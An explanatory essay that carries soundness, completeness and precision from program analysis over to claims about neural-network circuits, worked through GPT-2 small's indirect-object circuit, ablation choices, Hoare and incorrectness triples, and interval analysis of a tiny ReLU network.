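# Soundness, completeness and claims about neural network circuits

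## Programs, neural networks and circuits

Soundness and completeness are properties of partial descriptions. In program analysis, the branch of computer science that works out what a program can do without running it, an analysis is sound if every claim it produces is true, and complete if it produces every true claim of the kind in question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow, also publish partial descriptions. They usually describe a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that they hold responsible for some behaviour, and they tend to add a claim like "these parts do the task". Readers can take this as a strong claim about inputs nobody has tried, or as almost no claim about them.

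### Programs and their executions

An execution is one run of a program on one input. For example, a program that reads a whole number n and prints 100 divided by n − 7 has one execution for each number a user might type, and only the execution with n = 7 crashes. Testing the program on 1, 2 and 3 would not reveal the crash. A program analysis returns a single finite answer about all the executions, such as "this program may divide by zero". *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach's lecture notes for their course at Aarhus University, explains that tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain, whereas an analysis with the right approximations can check every possible execution.

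Rice's theorem makes approximation unavoidable. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. An automatic analysis that always finishes must therefore get some programs wrong or decline to answer, and its designer chooses which way it errs. One common design tracks only the lowest and highest values a variable can take. If n lies between 0 and 10, then n − 7 lies between −7 and 3, a range that includes zero, so the analysis is right to warn of a crash. If the program then gains a line that rejects odd numbers, the range stays the same, and the analysis still warns of a crash that can no longer happen.

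### A network as a program

A trained neural network is an unusually simple program, a fixed graph of arithmetic operations that turns numbers into numbers. Training sets its weights, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew for each input. A forward pass, one computation from input to output, corresponds to an execution of the program. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) write networks as programs in a small functional language whose basic operations are layers and have no side effects.

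The network discussed in most of what follows is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and combines information from their positions according to those weights. Each layer also contains an MLP, a small sub-network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers use as input.

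Rice's theorem does not rule out exact answers about GPT-2, because it concerns programs in general, which may loop forever, while a forward pass always ends. The number of possible prompts is also finite, so in principle one could settle any question about the model's outputs by trying them all, but there are far too many. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 at a time, according to *Adapting GPT, GPT-2 and BERT Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2021). That makes 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of 20 tokens, and about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ of full length. A machine that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷. He, Wu and colleagues observe in *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) that even with full access to a model's weights, researchers have to study it through finite samples.

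### The indirect object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI), a task narrow enough to examine closely. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should output "Mary", the indirect object. To solve the task, a model only needs to output the name that appears once. The researchers generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with common places, common objects and names from a list of 100, with the two names in either order.

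Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It is positive when the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of d makes the right name e^d times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 across 100,000 examples, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35, and the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

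Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over counting correct answers because it captures partial effects that don't change the answer and is unaffected by parts of the model that raise both names' logits equally. However, the difference can also grow because the wrong name's logit has fallen, so an intervention that merely damages a model that was favouring the wrong name can look like an improvement.

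### Components, ablation and patching

A component is a part of the network, such as a neuron, an image filter or an attention head, depending on the level of detail the researcher chooses. A circuit is a subset of the components and of the connections between them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ (about 10⁴³) subsets of heads alone.

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a substitute and watching what changes. To test what a circuit can do alone, researchers ablate every component outside it. They need a substitute because later parts of the network still take a value from each ablated component as input. Zero is a simple choice but an arbitrary one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think zero is a neutral state for a component. Later components may depend on the typical value of an earlier one, and setting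 the activation to zero removes that typical value as well.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps information that is constant across the set and removes information that varies, so the effect of the ablation depends on which set is used. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three different names. This removes the identity of each name but preserves the information that a name occurs in a given position. If they had averaged over the IOI sentences themselves, the average would also have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of every IOI sentence and necessary for the task.

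Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value from a run on one other prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice because the network really produces every substituted value. The paper also warns against confusing it with mean ablation, which inserts an average activation once, whereas resampling inserts many real activations in turn and averages their effects.

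Activation patching is the same operation on a carefully matched pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. It need not carry information about the sentence's language or the fact that the answer is a place, because both prompts share these. Researchers use these terms loosely, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching and resample ablation as the same thing.

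Patching an activation from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a normal run tests whether the original was necessary. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the output back, but corrupting A alone has no visible effect because B is still intact. A researcher who patches one component at a time, in only one direction, will therefore overlook components in one of these two arrangements.

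### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, using a form of patching that changes only the path between two chosen components. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
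|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
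| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The backup heads are a real case in which either of two components is enough. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three name movers together, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They also left the MLPs running throughout. The model can't do the task when every MLP after the first layer is ablated, so "these heads do the task" means that the heads do it together with the MLPs, whose role remained unexplained. They judged the circuit by how closely it matches the model, whether it leaves anything out and whether it contains anything unnecessary.

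The circuit's measured performance depends on the ablation method. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26 heads by average logit difference, on a scale where an empty circuit gets 0 and the whole model gets 1. The heads scored 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling. A claim about a circuit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what values the ablation substituted.

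### "For every", "there exists" and "on average"

A claim about a circuit also needs a domain, meaning a stated set or distribution of inputs, and a word that says how much of the domain it covers. Write g(x) for the gap between the circuit's output and the whole network's output on prompt x, and δ for the largest gap one is willing to count as a match. "These heads do the task" then has at least three readings:

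- There exists a prompt in the domain with g(x) ≤ δ.
- On average over the domain, g(x) is at most δ.
- For every prompt in the domain, g(x) ≤ δ.

A single run with a gap within δ proves the "there exists" reading, and a single run with a larger gap refutes the "for every" reading. One run can neither prove nor refute the claim that the average gap is within δ, which requires a sample large enough to estimate the average. The "for every" reading implies the average reading, which in turn implies the "there exists" reading, but neither converse holds.

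Published averages can be even weaker evidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Wang and colleagues compared the model's mean logit difference, 3.56, with the circuit's, which is 0.46 lower. If a model had a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, and its circuit had 6 on one and 0 on the other, the averages would be equal even though the circuit matched the model on neither prompt.

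The IOI circuit gives very different results under the three readings. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 sources of substitute activations and measured the gap on all million pairs using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence ranged from 0.03 to 14.64, with a mean of 5.15. The "there exists" claim is therefore true with a tolerance of 0.1. With a tolerance of 10, the "on average" claim is true but the "for every" claim is still false, although fewer than one pair in a hundred exceeds 10. In many of the worst cases, John gave Mary a kiss or a necklace, and the two researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The test was harsh because the substitute activations could come from a sentence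 about a different place and object, but all the prompts came from the original task.

An average score can hide rare failures. Zhang and colleagues separated the prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the 26 heads matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts it got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model erred on 225 of the 26,000 prompts in one of their test sets, so the disagreement on errors barely changes an overall score.

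How hard it is to check a "for every" claim depends on the domain. The IOI templates yield roughly 100 million sentences if places and objects each come from a list of 20 words, and one could run a model as small as GPT-2 on all of them. Resample ablation raises the count to more than 10¹⁶, because each sentence must be tested with each source of substitute activations. A result for the templates also can't be assumed to hold for similar sentences. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice, the model itself gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time.

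Some researchers weaken the requirement of agreement on every input. Palumbo and colleagues consider it much too strong in practice and ask for agreement with high probability over a distribution. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require agreement on every input within small regions around chosen inputs.

"There exists a circuit that does the task for every prompt" is a stronger claim than "for every prompt there exists a circuit that does the task", which allows a different circuit for each prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced IOI circuits one prompt at a time and found that they fall into distinct clusters. In GPT-2, the cluster depends heavily on which name comes first.

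## Soundness and completeness

Let P be a statement about a program, such as "this program never divides by zero", and let C(P) mean that an analysis claims P. The analysis is sound for P if C(P) implies P for every program, so that it never claims P falsely. It is complete for P if P implies C(P) for every program, so that it never misses a program for which P is true. Smaragdakis gave these definitions in *From Soundiness to Soundness* (2016), a talk to program analysis researchers. He wanted to rule out looser uses of "sound", such as for an analysis that works well or has a theory behind it. By his definition, an analysis can be sound even if nobody has proved that it is, and a proof about a simplified language does not make an analysis sound for the full language.

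The term "soundness" comes from logic, where a deductive system is sound if it proves only valid arguments. Xie, Naik and colleagues trace its spread in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*. For compilers, soundness meant preserving what a program does, and for bug detection it means being able to find every error of a certain class. Whether finding every error is soundness or completeness depends on what the tool claims, though it sounds more like completeness.

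### One definition, four guarantees

Smaragdakis examines four kinds of analysis. One is race detection, which looks for places where two threads of a program can use the same data at once without coordinating. Each report is a claim that the race can really happen, so a sound detector raises no false alarms, though it may miss most of the races in the program.

A type checker accepts or rejects a program before it runs. Accepting a program amounts to a claim that no execution will hit a type error, such as adding a number to a list. A sound type checker accepts no program that can hit such an error, but it may reject a harmless one, for example because the bad addition is in a branch that never runs.

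In an object-oriented language, a line such as `shape.draw()` can run different code for a circle and a square. A call-target analysis lists the methods that the line may call, which amounts to a claim that the line never calls any others. The list is sound if it contains every method the line calls in any execution, even if it contains methods the line never calls.

A must-alias analysis is meant to list pairs of expressions whose values are always equal. The list is sound if every pair on it meets this condition, even if the list omits other pairs that also meet it.

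The definition of soundness is the same for all four analyses, but the claims it applies to differ. Soundness rules out wrong entries in the output (false positives) for the race detector and the must-alias analysis, and omissions (false negatives) for the type checker and the call-target analysis.

Smaragdakis adds that the claim often exists only in the user's mind. If a tool prints five warnings, the claim may be that these five bugs are real, or that the program has no others. It is usually the first for tools that run the program and the second for static tools, so "sound" has opposite meanings in the two traditions. A published circuit is also a list with an unstated claim. "These 26 heads do the task" can mean that the model uses each of these heads, or that it uses no others, and evidence for one reading need not support the other.

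### The swap under negation

A verifier certifies programs as free of some kind of bug, and a bug finder claims that programs have one. Let P be "the program has no such bug", so that not-P is "the program has one". The two tools are then related as follows:

1. The verifier is sound for P, so C(P) implies P.
2. Therefore not-P implies not-C(P): if the program has a bug, the verifier does not certify it.
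3. Suppose that silence about P counts as claiming not-P, so that not-C(P) implies C(not-P).
4. Therefore not-P implies C(not-P): if the program has a bug, the analysis claims that it has one. That is completeness for not-P.

Smaragdakis says that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". A complete verifier is also a sound bug finder, as long as the analysis never claims both P and not-P.

The division program from the previous section shows how the two terms swap. The range from −7 to 3 includes zero, so the analysis certifies neither the original program, which crashes when n = 7, nor the version that rejects odd numbers, which never crashes. As a verifier, the analysis certifies no unsafe program, but it is incomplete because it fails to certify the safe version. As a bug finder, it warns about both programs and misses no crash, but it is unsound because its warning about the safe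 version is false.

Step 3 is a premise, not a law of logic. The University of Washington lecture slides *Static & dynamic analysis* avoid it by wording the two answers differently. A verification tool reports either "program is right" or "program *might* be wrong", and a linting tool reports either "program is wrong" or "program *might* be right". Only one answer in each pair is a definite claim, so a "might be wrong" alarm can't be false, even when the program is right.

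The swap fails if an analysis can answer "unknown". An analysis that answers "unknown" for every program is sound for both P and not-P, because it never claims either, but it is complete for neither. The swap can be restored only by counting "unknown" as one of the other answers. If "unknown" counts as "has a bug", a sound verifier becomes a complete bug finder that raises false alarms. If it counts as "has no bug", a sound bug finder becomes a complete verifier that issues false certificates.

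Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example of the false certificates. Their verifiers check whether a neural network gives the same label to every input close to a given one, and a verifier is complete if it returns "true" whenever that is so. An ordinary search for a nearby input with a different label is complete if it runs on the deployed network and returns "true" after finding nothing, because it will always find nothing when no such input exists. But it also returns "true" when it misses an input that does exist, so it isn't sound. If it returned "unknown" after an unsuccessful search, it would no longer be complete.

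Ablation experiments involve the same choice. Ablating the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small had little effect because backup heads took over. Treating "no large effect" as "not used" would have excluded the name movers from the circuit, but the experiment alone supported only "unknown".

### Precision

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. "Anything may happen" is a sound answer to every question about what a program may do. A verifier that certifies nothing is sound, and so is a race detector that reports nothing. Completeness alone is just as easy, because an analysis that makes every possible claim includes all the true ones.

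What separates a useful sound analysis from a useless one is precision. Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, define it as the degree to which an analysis avoids spurious results, meaning behaviours that it allows for but that no execution shows. In the version of the division program that rejects odd numbers, n − 7 has six possible values: −7, −5, −3, −1, 1 and 3. All of these answers about it are sound:

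- "Any whole number" is no help.
- "Between −7 and 3" allows eleven values, five of them spurious, and one of the five is zero.
- "An odd number" allows infinitely many spurious values, but zero is not among them.

Only the last answer proves that the program can't crash, although it excludes far fewer numbers than the range does. The precision an analysis needs therefore depends on the question. Combining the range with oddness gives exactly the six true values. An analysis that always gave such exact answers would be both sound and complete, but Rice's theorem shows that no such analysis is possible for programs in general.

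In principle, an analysis can become more precise without losing soundness, by discarding only behaviours that never occur. Evidence about real tools is mixed. In *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024) compared tools that build call graphs, which record which methods in a program may call which others. The more precise tools missed more of the methods that actually ran. However, *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) found that making analyses of Java programs more precise had little effect on how much they missed. The Android result may therefore reflect how those tools were built more than a general conflict between precision and soundness.

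### Other meanings of "complete"

Several neighbouring fields use "complete" for other properties, and some of these properties apply to objects that contain no claims. Below, "complete" without a qualifier has the meaning given in the first row.

| Field | What is complete | Condition | What the condition still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program analysis | An analysis | It claims every truth of the kind in question | False claims |
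| Logic | A proof system | It proves every valid formula | Proofs of invalid formulas |
| Logic | A theory | It proves or refutes every sentence | False theorems |
| Abstract interpretation | An analysis of a given program | It loses no precision beyond what its descriptions force on it | Spurious values that its descriptions can't exclude |
| Neural network verification | A verifier | It decides every query | Wrongly answering that a property holds |
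| Attribution methods | A set of scores | The scores add up to the change in the output | High scores for irrelevant inputs |
| Circuit papers | A circuit | It leaves out nothing the network uses for the task | Components the task does not need |

Kurt Gödel's best-known theorems use the two senses of completeness from logic. His completeness theorem shows that the proof system of standard first-order logic is complete, meaning that it proves every valid formula. His incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory is incomplete if it includes basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms, meaning that there is some sentence the theory can neither prove nor refute. The sense used for proof systems matches the one in program analysis, except that it concerns what a system can prove rather than what an analysis claims.

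Abstract interpretation is a general theory of approximate analysis. Such an analysis computes with descriptions of sets of values, for example ranges, instead of the values themselves. In *Analyzing Program Analyses*, Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato (2015) use two small programs to show what completeness means in this theory. The first sets x to 9 and subtracts 1 as long as x is positive. It ends with x = 0, and an analysis with ranges finds exactly that. The second subtracts 2 each time, so x runs through 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 and ends at −1. The best result the analysis can reach for this program is "between −1 and 0".

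The error arises at the exit test. Let α(S) be the smallest range that contains a set of values S, f a step of the program, and f♯ the analysis's version of that step. The analysis is complete for the step if α(f(S)) = f♯(α(S)), meaning that approximating before the step gives the same result as approximating after it. In the second program, S is {−1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9} and the step keeps the values that are not positive. Approximating after the step gives the range from −1 to −1. Approximating before it gives the range from −1 to 9, which contains zero, and the step then keeps zero.

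When such an analysis is complete for a program, every alarm it raises about a property it can express is a true alarm. But Giacobazzi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can list exactly the programs for which a non-trivial abstraction is complete. A complete analysis can also be imprecise. If a program leaves x at either 1 or 3, the best possible range is "between 1 and 3", and an analysis that gives this range counts as complete even though x is never 2. An analysis whose only possible result is "any value" is complete for every program.

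Definitions of completeness differ even within neural network verification. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires that a complete solver never return "unknown" and that the property really fail whenever the solver returns "violated". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample for every network in finite time. A solver that wrongly reports a violation is therefore unsound under the 2024 definition but incomplete under the 2019 one. Both definitions require an answer whether the property is true or false, which makes them closer to the logician's definition of a complete theory than to Smaragdakis's definition of a complete analysis, which doesn't require an answer when the property is false.

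An attribution method divides a network's output among its inputs. If the output is 1 on a neutral baseline input and 5 on the input of interest, a complete set of scores adds up to 4. Scores of 3 and 1 meet this condition, but so do scores of 100 and −96. Completeness constrains only the total, so it does little to show which input mattered.

A circuit is complete if it omits nothing that the network uses for the task. If we read a circuit as the claim "the network uses nothing else for this task", then completeness makes that claim sound. The whole network is always complete because it omits nothing, so the claim rules nothing out. The statement "anything may happen" is always sound for the same reason.

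### Soundy analyses

Even soundness is rare in analyses of large programs written in ordinary languages. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a paper by ten researchers, reports that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that avoided deliberately unsound choices. The paper uses "whole-program" for analyses that must model data shared across a program, unlike modular ones such as type systems.

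A few language features cause the difficulty. In Java, a program can use reflection to load a class named in a piece of text, perhaps one it has just read from a file. In JavaScript, `eval` runs a piece of text as code. A sound analysis would have to assume that the text could be anything, and most of the behaviours it allowed for would be spurious. Livshits and colleagues explain that this imprecision also tends to slow the analysis, because it must compute and store enormous results. Tool builders therefore often let the analysis treat `eval` as doing nothing, unless it can work out the text in advance.

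Livshits and colleagues call an analysis soundy if it over-approximates most language features, allowing for everything they might do, but deliberately under-approximates a subset that experts know well. They defend this as a reasonable compromise because many uses, such as code completion and bug finding, tolerate some omissions. Xie and colleagues similarly weigh missed errors against computing time and the user's effort. They expect sound tools mainly where soundness adds little to either or where a missed bug would be catastrophic.

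Livshits and colleagues object to hiding the compromise. They ask researchers who publish a soundy analysis to explain the general implications of its unsound choices and to measure their effect on the programs under test, at least by comparing the results with what those programs do when they run. They also want each programming language to have guidelines on which features a paper should discuss. Readers learn little from a statement such as "sound except for `eval`" if nearly every large program uses `eval`.

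*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) examined Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform, on code from six open-source projects. Clousot analysed 33% of methods soundly. In the rest it relied on unsound assumptions, which real executions violated in 2–26% of the methods. The researchers inspected these methods by hand and found no missed errors.

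Samhi and colleagues ran 13 tools on 1,000 Android apps and found that the tools missed, on average, 61% of the methods that the apps called when they ran. The tools may have missed many more methods that these runs did not reveal, because the random inputs exercised only 8% of the average app's methods. In a test on the malware Scylla, only 4 of the 13 tools produced a call graph that reached the point where the malicious code starts.

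One criticism of "soundy" is that it has no fixed meaning. A sound analysis misses no behaviour, while a soundy one may neglect whatever features experts have agreed to leave out, and that list varies by language and changes over time. Two soundy tools for the same language can therefore offer different guarantees. Zhong, Wold and Windmann (2026), in *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth*, compared four Java frameworks and concluded that they use incompatible notions of a correct call graph. In one example, a program stores a small function in a variable and then calls it. With default settings, WALA found the call to the code inside the function and Soot missed it, even though Soot was running the coarser algorithm, which in theory should list at least as many calls.

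Users also cannot tell from published declarations whether a result for their own program is sound. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*, note that users can look up how many reflection test cases the tool OPAL handles (6 of 16), but not whether it handles the pattern in their program.

### Measured unsoundness and defensive analysis

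Smaragdakis, who co-wrote the manifesto, proposed two ways forward in his talk. One is to measure unsoundness and push it towards zero, which gives "more sound" and "less sound" a meaning. Better guesses about dynamic features help. If a program loads an unknown class, creates an object from it and later treats the object as an `Event`, the analysis can infer that the class was probably a kind of `Event`. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* measures such gains. Standard analyses captured a median of 88.4% of what happened in test runs, and the best support for dynamic features raised this to 93.5% but made the analysis much slower.

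Rafieian and colleagues use measurement to produce warnings about particular programs. Their system looks for calls that occur in test runs but are missing from a tool's call graph. A language model agent traces each omission to a place in the tool's code, and the system inserts a warning there. On programs the system had not seen, the warnings flagged 74–92% of the unsoundness. Like every measurement of this kind, that percentage counts only omissions that some run exposed, so no number of matching runs can prove that an analysis is sound, although a single missed call proves that it is unsound.

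Smaragdakis's other proposal, defensive analysis, keeps full soundness and gives up coverage. In *Defensive Points-To Analysis*, Smaragdakis and Kastrinis (2018) describe the change as a different form of theorem. The conventional theorem guarantees that, for every program in a restricted language and every execution of a restricted kind, the analysis result allows for that execution. In one collection of 461 Java programs, about 80% fall outside the restricted language because of reflection alone. The defensive theorem covers nearly all programs, but for each program p the analysis returns a set of program points, Claim(p), and the guarantee applies only to what happens at those points.

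Their analysis computes the set of objects each variable may refer to. Suppose a program stores a new object in `y.fld` and then copies `y.fld` into `x`. If the analysis can establish that nothing in between could have changed `y.fld`, it lists that one object for `x`. If the program calls unknown code in between, the analysis leaves the set for `x` empty. An empty set here means that the analysis has not determined what `x` may refer to, whereas in a conventional analysis it would mean that `x` refers to no object.

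In the talk, Smaragdakis reported that defensive analysis gives non-empty sets, and so real bounds, for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs. The 2018 paper gives a median of 35.5% of variables for results that hold unconditionally, and 45.6% when it includes results that hold only for calls from a particular place. The analysis is precise for the variables it bounds, listing an average of 1.03 objects per variable, compared with 1.51 for a state-of-the-art unsound analysis of the same variables.

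A compiler can safely act on these answers, whereas an unsound answer might lead it to change what the program does. One common optimisation replaces a call whose target is chosen at run time with a direct call when only one target is possible. Defensive analysis justified this unconditionally for a median of 38.7% of the calls that the unsound analysis had resolved. That figure assumes that threads take turns when they use shared data, which Java does not guarantee. When Smaragdakis and Kastrinis dropped the assumption, the figure fell to 36%.

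## May-analysis and must-analysis

A program's state is an assignment of values to its variables. For a program c and a set of starting states P, post(c, P) is the exact set of states in which c can end. An analysis can rarely compute post(c, P), so it computes another set Q instead. What Q guarantees depends on which of the two sets contains the other.

May-analysis computes an over-approximation of what can happen, meaning that Q contains everything in the exact set and perhaps more. Anything outside Q therefore never occurs. Must-analysis computes an under-approximation, meaning that Q contains only members of the exact set, though perhaps not all of them, so anything in Q does occur.

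### Hoare triples and incorrectness triples

Each inclusion has its own logic. Tony Hoare's logic of 1969 proves statements of the form {P} c {Q}, known as Hoare triples. Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic of 2020 proves statements of the form [P] c [Q]. The two men later worked on a common algebra for both logics, and Möller, O'Hearn and Hoare, in *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*, define each triple by comparing Q with the exact set:

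- {P} c {Q} holds if post(c, P) ⊆ Q.
- [P] c [Q] holds if Q ⊆ post(c, P).

*Program analysis*, a doctoral course lecture (Bruni and Gori, 2024), restates the two inclusions with quantifiers. A Hoare triple means that every final state the program can reach from P is in Q. An incorrectness triple means that the program can reach every state in Q from some state in P. Hoare triples prove that bugs are absent, and incorrectness triples prove that they are present. Neither guarantees that the program always finishes. A Hoare triple holds even for a program that loops forever, because such a program has no final state outside Q.

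For example, suppose a program takes a whole number x from 0 to 10 and sets y to x². The exact set of values for y is the eleven squares from 0 to 100. Interval analysis, the range-tracking method from the division example, gives the range 0 to 100. Testing the program with x = 3 and x = 7 gives the set {9, 49}.

| Can y have this value? | Interval analysis | Two tests | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
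| 101 | No | Unknown | No |
| 50 | Perhaps | Unknown | No |
| 49 | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| 64 | Perhaps | Unknown | Yes |

If a later line of the program crashes when y = 50, interval analysis raises a false alarm. The tests raise no false alarms, but they would miss a crash at y = 64. Even together, the two methods leave both 50 and 64 undecided.

A valid Hoare triple stays valid if Q is enlarged, and a valid incorrectness triple stays valid if Q is shrunk. A Hoare triple therefore always holds if Q contains every state, and an incorrectness triple always holds if Q is empty. Being able to shrink Q makes incorrectness logic practical for large programs. A slide that Bruni and Gori credit to O'Hearn explains the trade-off in terms of paths, the different routes an execution can take through the code. A proof of correctness can omit details along a path but must cover every path, while a proof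 of incorrectness must keep the details but can skip some paths.

Those details can make a plausible incorrectness triple false. Verscht, Wáng and Kaminski (2025), in *Partial Incorrectness Logic*, consider a program that adds 1 to y if x is even and doubles y if x is odd. Starting from y = 10, the program can end with y = 11. But the triple [y = 10] c [y = 11] is false, because "y = 11" also describes the state with x = 1 and y = 11, and no execution ends there. The triple becomes true if Q also requires x to be even. Similarly, in the squares example, the test at x = 3 proves that the state "x = 3 and y = 9" occurs, but not that every state with y = 9 does.

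Verscht and colleagues propose a weaker triple that allows Q to include states that no execution can reach from any start. It is easier to prove, but it can hold even if no state in Q is reachable, so proving a bug also requires proving that Q is reachable.

The two kinds of triple constrain each other. If {P} c {Q} holds, then any result of a test that starts in P must lie in Q. For example, the test at x = 7 gives y = 49, which refutes the claim that y never exceeds 40 when x runs from 0 to 10.

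### Interval analysis of a small network

The same two methods apply to a neural network. Take a network with two neurons that computes y = relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. Let x be any number from −1 to 1. Interval analysis proceeds in three steps:

1. Since x lies in [−1, 1], relu(x) lies in [0, 1].
2. Since −x also lies in [−1, 1], relu(−x) lies in [0, 1].
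3. The sum of two numbers in [0, 1] lies in [0, 2].

The output y is the absolute value of x, so the exact set of outputs is [0, 1]. Interval analysis gives an interval twice as long. Running the network on −0.5 and 0.25 proves that the outputs 0.5 and 0.25 occur, but gives no information about the infinitely many others. If the network is safe only when y stays below 1.5, interval analysis raises a false alarm, and no number of samples can prove that the alarm is false.

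The error arises because the analysis keeps the range of each neuron's output but loses the correlation between them, which comes from their shared input x. Whenever one neuron is active, the other outputs zero. Plotted against each other, the possible pairs of outputs form two sides of a square, which meet at the corner (0, 0). The two intervals describe the whole square, including the opposite corner (1, 1), where the sum is 2. No input produces that pair, because the first neuron outputs 1 only when x = 1 and the second only when x = −1.

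Splitting the input range restores the correlation. For x in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs zero and the second lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the second neuron outputs zero and the first lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The combined answer is exact, but larger networks can take far more computation, because n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

Ordinary programs raise the same difficulty. *Reasoning About the Unknown in Static Analysis*, by Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, describes a program that reads a character from the user, opens a file if the character is "y", does some work, and closes the file if the character is "y". The program always closes the file if it opened it. A simple analysis represents every unknown value by the same symbol, which stands for any value. It therefore allows the character to be "y" at the first check and something else at the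 second, and reports an error that can't happen. Dillig and colleagues instead give each unknown value its own name, such as β. The error would then require β to be both "y" and not "y", so the analysis can rule it out. However, real programs contain so many unknown values that naming them all overwhelms the solver, and much of the paper is about eliminating the names without changing the answers.

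How much precision an analysis loses also depends on the inputs. *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, by Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, analyses a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number. If the input can be any odd number, interval analysis returns "0 or more", which causes the same false alarm about division by zero as in the earlier program. If the input can be any negative odd number, the analysis correctly returns "1 or more".

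### Abstraction and concretization

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory of abstract interpretation and presented it in *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) as a common framework for techniques that had seemed unrelated. The theory uses two functions. The abstraction function α turns a set of values into a description, and the concretization function γ turns a description back into the set of all values it allows. If the descriptions are ranges of whole numbers, α({−1, 0, 2}) is the range from −1 to 2, and γ of that range is {−1, 0, 1, 2}. Applying α and then γ can add values, as it added 1 here, but it never removes them, so S ⊆ γ(α(S)) for every set S.

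As before, f is one step of a program and f♯ is the analysis's version of it. The abstract step is sound if, for every set S,

f(S) ⊆ γ(f♯(α(S))).

In words, if we describe the inputs, apply the abstract step and expand the result, we get at least every value the real step can produce. Bruni and colleagues write the same condition as αf ≤ f♯α, where "≤" means "is at least as precise as". Replacing "≤" with "=" gives the earlier condition for completeness.

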